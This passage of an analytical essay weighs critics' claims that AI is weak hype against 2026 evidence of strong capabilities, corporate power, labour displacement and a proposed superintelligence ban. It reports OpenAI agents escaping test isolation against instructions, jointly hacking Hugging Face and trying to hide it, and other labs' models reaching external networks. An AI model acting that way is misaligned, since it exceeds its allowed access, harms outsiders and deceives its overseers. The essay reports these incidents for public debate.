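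Many experts who took AI seriously were also surprised. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a short list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

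Williams also gives the critics their best reply. This kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so AI might be able to answer the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Computer security is one field beyond mathematics where AI has clearly become powerful. On December 1, the British government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which its staff had designed with no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. No model had beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until that April.

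Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. The article also notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the ordinary version to break into a real company.

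AI models have, however, broken into real systems without being asked to. Phillips describes a group of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test. They got onto the internet against explicit instructions, worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had reached external networks during tests.

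Anthropic examined four such cases in its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

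### Powerful and faulty

These results refute the claim that AI only recombines text and can't do anything difficult. Bender's remark about "random actions" also fails, because random actions wouldn't get through a hardened network twelve times out of twelve. What happened to Hugging Face is evidence against the view that AI acting against its makers' instructions is science fiction, though none of these models came anywhere near threatening humanity.

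Gebru's claim that the systems are faulty has held up much better. A model that breaks into a stranger's computers because it has misjudged a test is badly faulty. A system can be both powerful and flawed, and its power makes the flaws more dangerous, just as bad brakes are more dangerous in a fast car than in a slow one. AI Now treats the two descriptions as opposites when it complains that warnings of extinction paint AI as all-powerful "when in reality they're flawed".

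Hanna similarly said on the podcast that what an agent does depends on the "hooks" people give it and the control they hand over. This applies well to Anthropic's incidents, in which people made the mistake that let the models out, but less well to OpenAI's, in which the agents got past barriers people had put up to stop them. OpenAI is still responsible for what its agents did because it owns them.

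The incidents also strengthen Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can properly test a system with no defined task. Companies harmed outsiders while testing what their models could do. The AI Security Institute had its own incident during a routine test, and on October 1 it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. If a specialist government body has trouble containing these systems, an ordinary business that buys one can't be expected to do better.

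Gebru is also right that nobody has built a machine god. The story of a godlike AI depends on recursive self-improvement, and the evidence for that is mixed. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

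In an interview The News International published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His claim and DeepMind's report could both be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed because the easy improvements had run out, AI's help might have been just enough to keep it steady. The report is good evidence that no runaway process had begun at DeepMind by October, but it doesn't rule one out for 2027, and it covers only one company.

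### What changes if AI is strong

If the critics are right and AI is weak, the machine god story is mainly a sales device. Investors then lose money when the product disappoints, and customers who trust it too much get hurt in the meantime. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. Overstatement also makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes.

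Corporate power tends not to last if it rests on a weak product, though. A hospital can cancel its subscription to a chatbot that invents diagnoses, and a government can stop listening to a chief executive whose predictions keep failing. The companies would then have trouble paying for their data centres and lobbyists.

If AI is as powerful as its makers say, critics can no longer claim that the companies made up its power. But their case against corporate concentration gets much stronger, because control over the technology matters more. Zero Energy gives a small example. The institute could run its test only on a version of the model without safeguards, which the public doesn't get. OpenAI can therefore decide whether a bank's security team gets the same help as a government's, a decision that matters because the model can hack.

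Mathematics is another example. Williams describes a six-month period in which OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, about the movement of fluids, and released 706 significant results at once, before Alpöge's proof. Both companies had models and computing power that few university departments have. If research comes to depend on such resources, their owners will influence which questions mathematicians get to answer.

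The trusted-builder argument also becomes more plausible if AI is strong. A company that says it can't give everybody an unrestricted hacking tool has a point. Critics can't answer it by denying that the tool works, but they can accept that it does and ask why the company should decide who gets it. Elected governments already decide who may handle explosives. The British institute shows that a public body can employ people able to test these systems, so the companies aren't the only possible experts.

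Strong AI would also create a difficulty for Gebru's legal remedy, which is for courts and regulators to treat AI like any other product. Liability works reasonably well when a company sells biased hiring software, because the victims can sue and the company can pay, but it works badly for an accident so large that the company would go bankrupt before it had compensated most of the victims. That is one reason governments license nuclear power stations in advance. The stronger AI gets, the more a critic of the companies needs rules that apply before a product is released, including perhaps the licences that accelerationists call a cartel.

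On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Nathalie Maréchal said that the AI industry's political project is to replace labour and so eliminate its political power. She also said it is a fallacy to think that machines can replace everything people do. These claims are only partly compatible. An employer can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even if the machine is bad, at least until workers notice that nobody is being replaced. But if the machine can't do the work, workers will keep most of their bargaining power, so the project can succeed only if AI is more capable than Maréchal believes.

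AI Now avoids this problem by arguing that the companies' power is objectionable whether or not AI works well. Critics who rely on that argument have lost very little credibility in 2026, while those who told the public there was nothing to control have lost a good deal and may have made it harder to persuade people that control matters.

### People who accept both dangers

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks that AI may well be able to do what its makers want, and that this is the best reason to oppose them. In his book *Obsolete*, he describes AGI as a machine that produces labour, the way other machines produce shoes or steel. An employer who owns such a machine no longer depends on workers. In his Jacobin review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Christopher Webb notes that the companies say this openly, as OpenAI does in its charter's definition of AGI.

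Lovely sorts the debate into worriers, accelerationists and critics, and Webb thinks Lovely refutes many of their arguments. Lovely calls himself a "reformer". He argues that present harms and possible catastrophes have the same causes: competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. Competition gives a company reason to release a chatbot before it knows how the chatbot talks to a suicidal teenager, and to release a more capable model before it knows whether the model will obey instructions.

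Lovely develops the economic argument in Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), an article adapted from the book. It starts with Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, who studied how to divide factory work into small tasks and watch the people who did them. Lovely sees today's AI companies as finishing that project. As a sign of how few people they need, he cites their market value per employee, which was between $140 million and $167 million at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, compared with between $3.5 million and $30 million at the most valuable companies of recent decades.

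Lovely writes that if machines could replace human labour across the board, people's economic position would depend on the wealth they had when their work stopped being worth paying for. He compares this to musical chairs, where anyone who owned shares in Anthropic when the music stopped would be rich, but those with only a good salary wouldn't be.

Market value per employee is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on what investors expect. A high figure could mean that AI lets a few people produce a great deal, or that the shares are overpriced. The article also offers more direct evidence about jobs, citing Stanford economists who found in payroll data that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in just over a year. This drop is worrying, but it concerns one age group, and Lovely himself says it is hard to know definitively whether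 companies can automate their workers away.

According to the publisher's description of Lovely's book, people let the attempt continue because they don't know about it, don't think it will work, or don't think anyone can stop it. The companies encourage the belief that no one can stop it when they call AI inevitable, and Bender and Hanna encourage the belief that it won't work. Kagan-Kans (2026) similarly complains in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has convinced itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. Phillips, who also writes from the left, accepts that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, but points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf was real. He wants trade unions and the state to confront AI together.

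Bernie Sanders has linked the two dangers in Congress. On September 3, 2026, several days before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, says the bill is meant to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before.

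The critics had been objecting to Sanders's language for months. Muldowney (2025), in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, a newsletter from Bender and Hanna's podcast, accused him of "platforming boosterism". Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026) summarises a May 12 social media post in which Gebru criticised him for adopting doomers' views. According to that summary, she argued that calling AI godlike or demonic helps companies that claim to be building a super-brain, even if the speaker means to attack them.

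Gebru's objection is about marketing. Some investors may plausibly hear a senator's warning as a recommendation, but they would also hear him promise to ban the product. Maréchal raised a better objection on the podcast. She said that people who discuss nuclear weapons never treat the bombs as if they made decisions, whereas Sanders and his guests treat the AI itself as the danger and overlook its owners. In another clip from the same event, though, Sanders blamed "the richest, most powerful people in the world" for building a runaway train. His bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also puts the duty on the owners. His and Casar's summary says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy such a system.

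Bender doubted that a treaty could work, because governments would be making promises about what private companies do. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already requires its members to control private chemical companies and let international inspectors into their plants. Private ownership is not the obstacle to a treaty, though chips and software may be harder to inspect than chemical plants.

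The bill's definition of superintelligence is a more serious weakness. It covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That sounds more like AGI than a machine far beyond the best humans. One lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify, and another that they don't because they still fail at ordinary tasks. The dispute over what AI can do would then move to the courts, where the companies can afford the most expert witnesses.

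### "Normal technology"

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a third view, arguing that AI could be as important as electricity and still be something people control and adopt gradually. They distinguished inventing a new method from building products with it, and both from the slow work of reorganising a business around those products. Factory owners could buy electric motors for decades before electricity did much for productivity, because they first had to redesign their factories.

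One example is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. On this view, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of how fast methods are improving, but not much evidence of how soon AI will run a hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, since an extremely capable system can still have only the access that people give it. They therefore prefer making society more resilient to trying to keep AI away from people who would misuse it. For example, AI could be used to find and fix weaknesses in software. They warn that restricting access would leave a few companies in control of AI and everyone else dependent on those companies not to fail. This is close to Gebru and Hao's conclusion, but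 it doesn't assume that AI only repeats patterns in language without understanding them.

*AI as Normal Technology* is more conditional than its title suggests. In November 2025, its writers published a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk* with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks and might still fail at mundane tasks, which describes 2026 fairly well. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about timing.

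Two developments since then fit the theory poorly. Businesses have adopted AI quickly enough to increase Anthropic's revenue twelvefold in a year, although a software company can change its tools much faster than a hospital can. The break-ins are harder to reconcile with the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to limit what AI can do by choosing where to give it access, but nobody at Hugging Face chose to give OpenAI's agents access. They would answer that better security is the solution, and defenders can use the same models as attackers. But defenders would have to get those models from OpenAI or one of its few rivals, or wait some months for a version that anyone can download.
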